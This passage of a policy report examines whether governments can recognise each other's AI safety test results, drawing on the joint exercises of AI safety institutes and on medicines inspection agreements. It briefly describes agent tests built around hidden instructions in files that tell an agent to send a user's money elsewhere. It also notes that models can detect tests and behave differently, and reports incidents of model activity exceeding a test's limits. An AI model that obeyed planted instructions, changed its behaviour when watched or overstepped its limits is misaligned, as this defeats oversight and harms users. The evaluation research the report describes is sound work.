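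The second test, SQuAD 2.0, checks reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The score, out of 100, reflects how much of the model's answer is correct and how much of the correct answer it includes. The teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways for this test.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
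|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this test | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

Comparing logs can explain the gap between 73.3 and 82.7, but this time there is no mistake to fix, because the teams were measuring slightly different things. The British score measures how well the model reads with little help, and the American one how well it reads after someone has worked on the prompt.

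If a law imposed extra duties on any model that scored 80 or more on this test, Llama 3.1 405B would have had those duties in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore. The threshold is invented, and neither school maths nor reading comprehension is a test of danger. The British margin of error, 0.4 points, covers how much the score might move if the British team repeated its own test, but not how much it would move with the American prompts. Under such a law, a government could spare a developer the extra duties just by putting less effort into prompting.

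### Joint tests in ten languages

The Network presented its next exercise in Paris in February 2025. The institutes mainly wanted to know whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). They translated these into nine other languages, creating more than 6,000 new prompts, and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded each response as acceptable or not, and then people who knew the language graded the responses too.

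The human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's responses on average and 73.7% of the other's. The AI grader disagreed with them on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, they disagreed because the AI grader missed harmful information that the tested model gave after opening with a warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man, and the response mixed practical advice with legal cautions. The AI grader accepted it because of the cautions, but the human grader thought the response encouraged the user to go ahead.

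Human graders were not fully consistent either, and some changed their minds when they reread a prompt. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts written to test malicious use no longer did so. This kind of grading has something in common with drug approval, since two careful people can apply different standards to the same response.

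The exercise is better evidence about graders than about whether institutes working separately would get the same results. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia reran any of them, one language each. Most of the published results come from a single run, after repeat runs in a few languages looked consistent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya graded the Kiswahili responses and wrote up the findings, but neither chose the models nor repeated the evaluation.

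Britain led a smaller strand of the exercise, which tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 800 runs on one set of tasks and 130,000 on a set from France, with ten attempts at each task. Having learned from the pilot, the members agreed on prompts and software before they started, which made the results quicker to review.

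### Joint tests of agents

The third exercise tested agents, which plan and use tools on their own. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in detail.

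In one half of the exercise, testers gave each of two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud or leak private information. Others looked harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to someone else. One model behaved acceptably in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%.

Grading was harder than it had been for plain text. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another disagreed on 23–41%. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question, the humans counted that as a failure, but some of the AI graders did not. People also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The reported scores also vary a little. One model's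 English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French section, possibly because the two teams left out different tasks.

The other half produced the best evidence that results are stable. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles. They all started from the same settings and then varied them one at a time. Neither rewording the prompt nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect on the success rate. The models solved almost no additional puzzles when the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. Temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less random, mattered for only one of the two models, although the detailed analysis and the summary of key findings differ on which one.

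Averages were much steadier than single attempts. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and the other model did the same on 39. An institute that tried each puzzle once could easily have reported a different list of what the model can do. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Testers' mistakes caused some failures, though anyone who saw only the scores would have attributed them to the model. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test computers, such as missing files or failed downloads, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

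### What the Network agreed in July 2026

The Network's first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out 20 months after the pilot (NAAIMES is the Network's abbreviation). It is guidance for outside testers, and much of it addresses problems that the joint exercises had exposed. Testers should:

- decide what the test is for, and define what it measures, before running it;
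- apply the same scoring criteria to every model;
- tune prompts on one set of questions and report results on a separate set, typically 20–30% of the total;
- run each question several times and report the uncertainty;
- check AI graders against human judgement on a sample of responses;
- keep full logs, and record the model version, the company running it, the code and every setting.

If an institute followed the last point, a discrepancy like Singapore's 89.9% would be much easier to trace. The guidance would still allow a gap like the one on the reading test. It lets testers adapt their prompts to each model when they want to find its best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Two institutes could both follow the guidance and report scores of 73 and 83, if one was measuring typical use and the other was looking for the model's limits. They would at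 least have to state their aims, so a reader could see why the scores differed.

The document covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out agents, safeguard tests, expert assessments, human uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. It also leaves open what testers with little money should do first and whether a cheaper version of a test is good practice.

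Some of these gaps reflect disagreements that members had already aired. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post by UK AISI, lists eight points of agreement, including that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, and five open questions. One open question is whether evaluations should use a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. Without such a theory, it is unclear to a government reading a foreign report what a score of 73 or 83 implies about danger.

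Individual members have since taken up three of the other questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France wrote about setting priorities, Canada about what to disclose and Singapore about testing whole AI systems instead of the model alone. Their papers are not agreed positions. The Network plans to turn to agents next.

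### Why scores move even when testers are careful

The largest source of variation is probably how much effort testers put into elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that differences in elicitation changed performance on certain agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how letting a model work for longer affects its scores. They ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with token limits 10 to 1,000 times higher than usual on the five main sets. Scores rose substantially on several sets, including mathematics and cybersecurity. Allowing more than one answer also helped on every set where they studied it. Newer models did better with the large limits, so a test with a fixed limit can understate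 the abilities of each new generation by more than the last.

This limits what anyone can conclude from the 2025 exercise, in which extra tokens made almost no difference, though Seah and colleagues had warned that more capable models might respond differently. It also makes it hard to write a lasting protocol. If governments keep the token limit fixed, their scores will become a less accurate measure of what the newest models can do, but if they raise it, the new scores will not be comparable with the old ones.

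Random variation can be large too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs, with identical settings, of a 95-task test of how well models use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. They varied partly because the AI grader wrote new marking criteria for every run. Averaging over more runs reduces this kind of error, but slowly. If the runs are independent, the standard error of an average over *n* runs is 5.4/√*n* points, so five runs reduce it to 2.4 points and it takes about 29 to reach one point. Most tests are probably steadier than this one, but a reader can't tell how steady a test is from a report of a single run.

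Often a test can't be repeated because the published result leaves out necessary details. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 5,079 published results on one popular test of knowledge and reasoning, and 98% of them lack at least one such detail. Reruns of public tests have had mixed results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared official records with local reruns. On one test, about 92% of individual scores matched. On another, the same recipe had selected different questions. On a third, the official records contained blank answers scored as zero, while the local models had written something.

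The model may also change after the test. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. An organisation that tested its system in March may therefore be using a different model in June.

The British institute has tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The one in its April report completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version, which McFadyen and colleagues report was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Both versions had the same name, so a government that relied on the April result would have needed to know which one it described. Even an unchanged model can perform differently depending on which provider runs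 it, because some providers compress models to save computing power or limit how much text the models can handle.

Tests also become less useful over time. Once most strong models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to compare. The Network's members acknowledged in 2024 that the maths and reading tests in their pilot had probably reached that point, but used them anyway to practise working together. A test can also lose its value if its questions end up in the data that developers train on. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). When his company built a 600-question chemistry test with the American institute, it therefore made sure that models had never seen the questions.

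If developers train on the questions in an AI test, their scores rise but become uninformative. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but it also stops other institutes from checking the result. Medicines inspectors do not have this problem, because manufacturers who read the rules on clean rooms make their factories cleaner.

Some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. NAAIMES advises testers to report any sign of this in a model's output, but warns that a model may detect a test without its output showing it. Factory managers also behave better when they know an inspector is coming, which is one reason for unannounced visits. Unannounced testing is harder with a model, because the content of the test may reveal that it is a test.

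### Inspectors disagree too

GMP inspectors work from a written standard that changes slowly, and the EU–US definition of equivalence barely changed between 1998 and 2017. The AI institutes' 2024 pilot used tests that were already nearly useless for comparing the best models, and their first common guidance covers only one kind of test.

Inspectors also have to use judgement, though, so it would be unfair to compare real AI tests with ideal inspections. The FDA's assessments of European inspectorates did not test whether European inspectors would find the same faults as the FDA's own teams. The agencies' published counts of inspections and certificates do not measure agreement between inspectors either, so two inspectorates might disagree about a plant as often as two institutes disagree about a model.

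AI testers can run the same test 23 times to see how much the results vary, whereas no medicines regulator inspects the same factory 23 times in identical conditions. When the FDA doubts an Italian report, it can send a team to the plant, but the team will see the plant as it is now. An AI institute can reread the full log of the original test, and it can run the test again if the developer still has the version that was tested and provides access. AI results look so unstable partly because people have measured their variation.

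Disagreement between testers does not by itself disqualify AI testing. But medicines inspectors who disagree are at least applying the same rules to a factory that changes little from month to month, while AI testers are still working out which tests to run. Their task is also getting harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as testers move from single models to whole systems and then to groups of agents.

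### What a second institute can reproduce

The EU–US agreement separates an inspector's findings from the decision that follows. The parts of an AI report can similarly be sorted by how far a second institute could confirm them.

| Part of the report | How a second institute could check it | How far the two should agree |
|---|---|---|
| Log of what the model did | Read it | Fully, if the log is complete |
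| Score that a program can verify, such as puzzles solved | Rerun the same version with the same settings and number of attempts | Within a margin of error |
| Score that depends on what counts as harmful | Grade the same responses again | Partly; human and AI graders disagreed on up to 41% of agent tasks |
| Finding that the model can do something | Confirm one genuine success in the log | Fully |
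| Finding that the model cannot do something | Try harder, with better prompts and more tokens | Only until someone succeeds |
| Conclusion about risk | Examine the reasoning | Experts may reasonably differ |

The April report on Mythos Preview contains most of these. The logs would record each step of the simulated attack, and a program can check whether a step succeeded. Another institute with the same version and setup could repeat the test, but it should not expect to get exactly 3 successes out of 10. With only 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so an institute that got one success, or six, would not have contradicted the British result.

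The finding that the model can complete the attack is much firmer than the success rate, because one real success is enough to establish it. Failure is weaker evidence, because if all ten attempts had failed, the model might have lacked the ability or the testers might have set the token limit too low. Performance was still improving at the highest token limit tried, so the success rate was probably an underestimate. A foreign government can therefore put more trust in a report that a model did something dangerous than in a report that it could not.

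The institute extrapolated from its test when it concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems. That conclusion depends on how closely a simulated network without active defenders resembles a real company's, which rerunning the simulation cannot establish. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the specific test settings. The Network likewise warned readers not to take its 2025 results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release.

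Many evaluators seem to expect disagreement about risk. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter to the companies that build the most advanced models. Among other things, the signatories ask each company to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them say openly where their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's own staff.

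Logs can be the hardest part of a report to share, even though they are the easiest to verify. A log of a model breaking into a network may also be a set of instructions for doing it, and a log of a secret test reveals the questions. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would still withhold such details. The EU and the FDA had a similar problem with trade secrets in inspection reports and solved it with a confidentiality arrangement. Without a similar arrangement, a foreign institute may receive the score and the conclusion about risk but not the log it would need to check them.

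## Who has access, skill and legal power in AI testing

To check a foreign test result, a government needs its own testers to have access to the model and the skill to examine it. It also needs legal power over the developer or the market to act on a bad result. A medicines inspectorate has to show that it has access, skill and legal power before the FDA will recognise it, and in late 2026 no AI institute could clearly show all three. The American centre probably has the best access to unreleased models, the British institute has about eight times as much money as the American centre, and the EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers.

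### Access, money and staff

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026). That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that built on earlier partnerships. The agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, including in classified environments. National-security specialists from other agencies can take part.

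CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its leadership has also been unstable. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

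An administration can reorganise the centre fairly easily unless Congress writes it into law. A House committee advanced a bill to do that in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The British institute has more money, but its access to models is less secure, and it had no access to Mythos 5.1. Keeping skilled staff is also difficult. Chris Canal's company, EquiStamp, has worked with the British government and the EU on AI testing. He told Axios, in *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, that several British officials had left for OpenAI at two weeks' notice or less while his firm was working with them. This is one contractor's account, but a company that sells models can usually pay testers far more than a government can.

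Australia's AI Safety Institute is smaller and was still being set up in late May 2026, but Australian testers had already tested open models in the Network's joint exercises. An institute without access agreements can learn a lot from such tests, though it can't use them to check a report on an unreleased American model.

Many countries have even less. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of 24 countries for the China-based World Internet Conference. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying that companies keep their commitments. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The assessment used public information, so it could underrate a capable government that keeps its testing secret. But it suggests that setting up an institute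 is much easier than giving it the ability to test the most advanced models.

### What the EU's AI Office can compel

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. It works under the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that lets the Commission compel developers of general-purpose models to cooperate. General-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on August 2, 2026.

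Suppose an American company sells a model in Europe, and the AI Office suspects that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act allow the following steps:

1. The office can demand documents, including the results of the company's own tests.
2. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the company's programming interface or by other technical means, including to source code.
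3. It can request that the company reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
4. If the company refuses access or ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the limit would be €600 million.

The Act places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

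The Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The AI Office may therefore have no power over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories or offers only to American customers, while CAISI's agreements do cover the period before release. Being able to fine companies also doesn't mean the office has skilled testers, and four months is too short to judge how well it uses its powers.

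### The seven criteria applied to AI testers

The table applies the seven criteria that the FDA used for European inspectorates, with "models" and "developers" in place of "medicines" and "factories". Australia's institute is too new to judge by these criteria.

| Criterion | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to inspect against a standard | No; depends on agreements | No; depends on goodwill | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market |
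| Ethical handling of conflicts of interest | In doubt; staff have moved closer to the White House | In doubt; some staff leave for developers they may have tested | In doubt; the Commission also promotes European AI |
| Ability to evaluate and reduce risks | Evaluates; cannot order changes | Evaluates and advises; cannot order changes | Can do both in law; short record |
| Oversight of developers in its jurisdiction | Wide but voluntary | Voluntary | Binding, but weak before a model goes on the market |
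| Sufficient resources | Probably not, at $10 million a year | Better; about eight times CAISI's budget | Can appoint outside experts; not yet proven |
| Trained staff | Yes, but with departures and no permanent head | Yes, but developers recruit them | Some; it took part in the joint hacking tests |
| Tools to protect the public | None of its own | Published advice | Restriction, withdrawal and fines |

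None of the three bodies clearly passes. The conflict-of-interest row lists reasons for doubt, not proven misconduct. A proper assessment would look at each body's internal rules and would need an agreed standard for an acceptable model, which AI testers still lack.

The jurisdiction criterion works badly for AI. The EU–US rule makes acceptance compulsory only for inspections of plants in the inspecting authority's own territory. If governments copied it for AI, most of the test results they had to accept would come from the United States and China. Accepting British tests of American models, which are some of the most useful independent tests, would be optional, as accepting FDA inspections in India is for the EU.

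It may also be unfair to assess an institute apart from its government. If CAISI finds a danger and another part of the US government has the power to stop the model, the American system as a whole could meet the last criterion. A foreign government would need to know how a finding leads to action before relying on that.

### How the US government stopped two models

President Trump signed an order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026 (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). It called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could get access to top models up to 30 days before release (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress, and that the order cited no law granting that authority.

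On June 12 the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Mythos 5. According to Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Anthropic had to take the models off the market altogether.

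Conner reports that OpenAI then limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lee and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both concluded that the government was now licensing models in practice. They have a good case, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to treat a request as an order.

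The government finished the framework around the beginning of August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the framework's text, records on its legal basis, and documents identifying its "trusted partners". On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. One was a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

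So the US government can stop a model, but that power has no visible link to a test result. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the administration gave little or no justification for the export controls. The institute also found it unclear which agency judges whether companies keep their commitments, or what would count as breaking them. A foreign government watching in June could not tell from the withdrawal what was wrong with the two models, or from their return what had changed. By contrast, an authority that refuses a document under the EU–US inspection agreement must give the other side its reasons.

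Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute would need the US government's permission as well as the developer's cooperation. The FDA has no comparable power to keep an Italian inspector out of a factory in Milan.

### Why a government may doubt a capable evaluator

A foreign government could accept that CAISI's testers are excellent and still hesitate to use their report, partly because they test their own country's companies. Medicines inspectors do this too, so it doesn't rule out trust by itself. But an inspectorate may oversee hundreds of factories, while the United States has only a few leading AI developers and regards them as vital to its power. The White House told the Associated Press that it would ensure "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology. Some critics worry that officials might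 alter or soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, though the Associated Press doesn't report a case of this.

American reports could also be biased against an American company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an opinion piece, suggested that the June withdrawal had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic over military use of its models than with fear of the models themselves. According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, a senior official on the president's AI task force, has said that the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Nobody outside the government can easily test these suspicions, but they mean that a foreign reader can't correct for bias just by assuming that American reports are too kind to American companies.

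A tester's national-security aims can limit what foreign governments learn from it. CAISI concentrates on abilities such as hacking, so its results would be little help to a government that wants to know how a chatbot handles private data in Kiswahili. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the focus on security overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Security agencies may also want to use a dangerous ability themselves, so a state that learns that a model can find unknown flaws in foreign software has a reason to keep it secret. There is no public evidence that CAISI has withheld a finding for that purpose.

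Secrecy makes the other doubts harder to settle. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on models. Without a report, a foreign government can't check how the centre reached its conclusions. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which increased the concern about independence. Defenders of the move think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. According to CNA, a White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

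Some secrecy is reasonable, and AI institutes could exchange full reports in confidence, as the FDA and the EU do. But sharing them through security channels would leave out many countries. Four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, but others, including Kenya and Japan, do not.

Other evaluators face similar doubts. The British institute depends on developers for access, so it has a reason not to offend them, even if that never affects its work. An American company might suspect the AI Office of using safety rules to help European competitors. But the British institute publishes detailed reports that outsiders can criticise, and a public law sets out the EU's legal powers. This gives a foreign government more information for judging their results than it has for an unpublished American result, though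 it doesn't guarantee that the results are correct.

### What governments have signed

Governments signed a series of agreements on AI testing in 2026, most of them about sharing. The clearest is the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (March 2026). It allows the two countries to exchange information on methods, tools and evaluations, carry out joint research and lend each other staff. The memorandum creates no "legally binding rights or obligations", provides no money and does not authorise the sharing of classified material. Either country can leave with six months' notice. If Canada found a dangerous ability in a model, it could tell Australia but would not have to, and Australia would not have to accept the finding.

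The British and Australian governments announced their own memorandum on May 25. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists sharing expertise, joint research and support for the Network. On July 8 the Canadian and South Korean institutes agreed to exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, according to Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). A country can receive a partner's evaluation without accepting it, and neither announcement mentions a duty to accept one.

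The standards agencies of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada are cooperating too. In June, they signed a memorandum to gain more influence over international AI rules, as Jhoo reported in *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (2026). Common standards would make it easier for one country to judge another's tests.

The British and Canadian governments came closest to the language of medicines agreements. In October they renewed a 2024 partnership and promised to work on standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", in a statement republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. They applied "recognition" to security practices, not to test results. Britain and Canada might agree on how to protect a model from theft, so that a developer who followed that method satisfied both, without either government having to accept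 the other's findings about what the model can do. They also plan to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes. If those plans go ahead, each government will at least see how the other works, which the FDA needed to do with European inspectorates before it trusted them.

The widest agreement is the Paris declaration of November 9. The Dutch government's text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit reported on the declaration, which remains open to others.

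The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to publish their "non-sensitive findings" in a shared public repository, using a standard format. This would help a government compare two reports. But the most dangerous findings are often sensitive, so the repository may lack the results that governments most need.

The promise of access for outside testers is weaker. Developers agree to support evaluations by qualified independent testers "where appropriate" and in keeping with existing arrangements. A company that now refuses to show its unreleased models to foreign institutes could keep refusing without clearly breaking this commitment. Governments and companies also commit to follow safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". As in the British–Canadian statement, recognition applies to standards, and the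 declaration does not oblige a state to accept another state's test result.

Critics have mostly attacked the lack of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents but that they would not work without regulators to follow up. The French group CeSIA also said that the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). They are right that a company can break these promises with few consequences. Still, binding law would not be enough on its own, as the stalled 1998 agreement on factory inspections showed. Comparable reports in a standard format would give AI institutes a better start than the FDA had then.

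### Article 39 and its limits

Article 39 of the EU AI Act provides a route to recognition, but for a different kind of testing. The Act requires an outside check of some AI products before they are sold. A "notified body", usually a private testing or certification company approved by an EU country, does the check and issues a certificate. Article 39 allows a body from outside the EU to do the same job if the EU has an agreement with the body's home country and the body either meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and competence, or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

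If the EU and Canada had an agreement on certifying AI software that reads medical scans, a Canadian laboratory could certify the software under EU rules, and the manufacturer could use that certificate to sell it in Europe. In one respect, this would go further than the EU–US agreement on medicines, because the EU would accept the laboratory's judgment that the software complies as well as the facts behind it. The EU could do so because the laboratory, unlike the FDA's inspectors, would be applying European law.

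Article 39 applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their use in areas such as medical devices, hiring and facial recognition. It matters only where the law requires an outside check, and developers of most hiring or credit-scoring systems can assess their own products. The systems that may need an outside check are mainly those that identify people by their bodies or faces, and AI in products that already need independent approval.

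General-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act, which does not use notified bodies. Their developers test them, and the AI Office can demand the results or run its own tests. A British report that a new model can break into company networks would therefore gain no legal status under Article 39, even if Britain and the EU signed an agreement. The AI Office could use the report as a reason to investigate, but it would have to reach its own conclusion.

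The Act's introductory recitals encourage the Commission to seek mutual recognition agreements with other countries for this kind of product certification, but not for government tests of the most advanced models.

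## Weighing or binding: which form suits which part of an AI evaluation

Governments that want to use each other's AI tests have options besides reliance and full recognition. They could agree to be bound only by the facts in a foreign report, run tests together, or let an international body certify each country's regulator. An AI report mixes raw records, scores and judgements, so the best design may differ for each.

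### Relying on a foreign report

Nobody seems to have proposed WHO's form of reliance for AI tests under that name, so the case for it here is largely this report's own. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. This policy brief sorts the possible dealings between the British institute and the EU's AI Office into four levels, from joint work to deliberate separation. One option it lists for cases where testing methods are uncertain is for both bodies to interpret the same evaluation separately.

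Reliance suits AI testing because reports vary so much in quality. A government can largely adopt a careful report by testers who had weeks of access, and give little weight to a hurried one. It can also add its own tests where the foreign work is limited, such as in languages the foreign testers did not cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that tests in English alone may understate what a model can do, because some of the relevant technical knowledge exists only in other languages. Japan could accept most of an American report on a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry and run only the Japanese questions itself.

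A government without testers, or without access to the model, can do none of this. It would read the foreign summary, adopt its conclusion and call the result its own decision, much like the medicines regulators that depend on certificates. Governments can build the skill, and the UK government (2023) promised to work with other countries to develop their own testing capability when it launched its institute. But this year's assessment by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the 24 countries were still weak in technical evaluation, so for now the objection holds in much of the world. Even there, reliance leaves a government free to judge what it knows best, such as whether its own hospitals are as poorly defended as the simulated network in a foreign test.

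### Accepting a whole evaluation

AI developers have made many of the public arguments for accepting checks done elsewhere. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to California's governor on behalf of OpenAI, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its rules once they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that CAISI can do tests that a state cannot, because the tests require sensitive information and national-security expertise.

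Repeated testing also carries some danger, because safeguards are lowered for testing and each extra test is another chance for an accident. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the test's intended limits.

Lehane's proposal would go further than recognition, because California would accept a signed agreement to be tested rather than a test result. A developer could in principle sign, do badly in CAISI's tests and still count as compliant in California.

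California, New York and Illinois have enacted a more careful version, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A state agency may designate a federal rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. A developer may then follow the federal rule instead, and breaking it counts as breaking state law. California and New York allow this only for reports of serious safety incidents. Illinois also allows it for developers' safety frameworks and independent audits.

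This is one-way recognition with an equivalence test, and the state keeps its power to punish violations. It covers duties to report and undergo audits, but does not oblige a state to accept that a particular model is safe. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the states have had little to recognise.

Between countries, there is less common law to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions, in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else, including which models they regulate. Of the 17 that define those models, 15 use a written description or the type of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself, along with a numerical threshold. If South Korea concluded that a model met its rules, that would mean little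 in a country whose rules cover something else.

Supporters of mutual recognition could answer that governments need to recognise only the measurement. In their brief, Thurnherr and colleagues list mutual recognition of evaluation results as an option for the closest level of cooperation. But they also allow each side to set its own risk thresholds, and call such choices political rather than scientific. If each side sets its own thresholds, governments would recognise much less than a whole evaluation.

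Some developers are also wary of letting compliance in one jurisdiction settle legal questions in another. Anthropic (2026) argues that following federal rules should not in itself protect a developer from liability under state law. By June 2026, OpenAI too opposed blanket protection from responsibility for severe harm (*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026), though it still wanted common standards that would let audits work across jurisdictions.

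### An illustration: what the right to check is worth

The figures in this example are invented. A foreign institute tests a new model and sends its report to a government, which has to decide whether to run its own check.

- The chance that the model poses a real hazard is 0.1.
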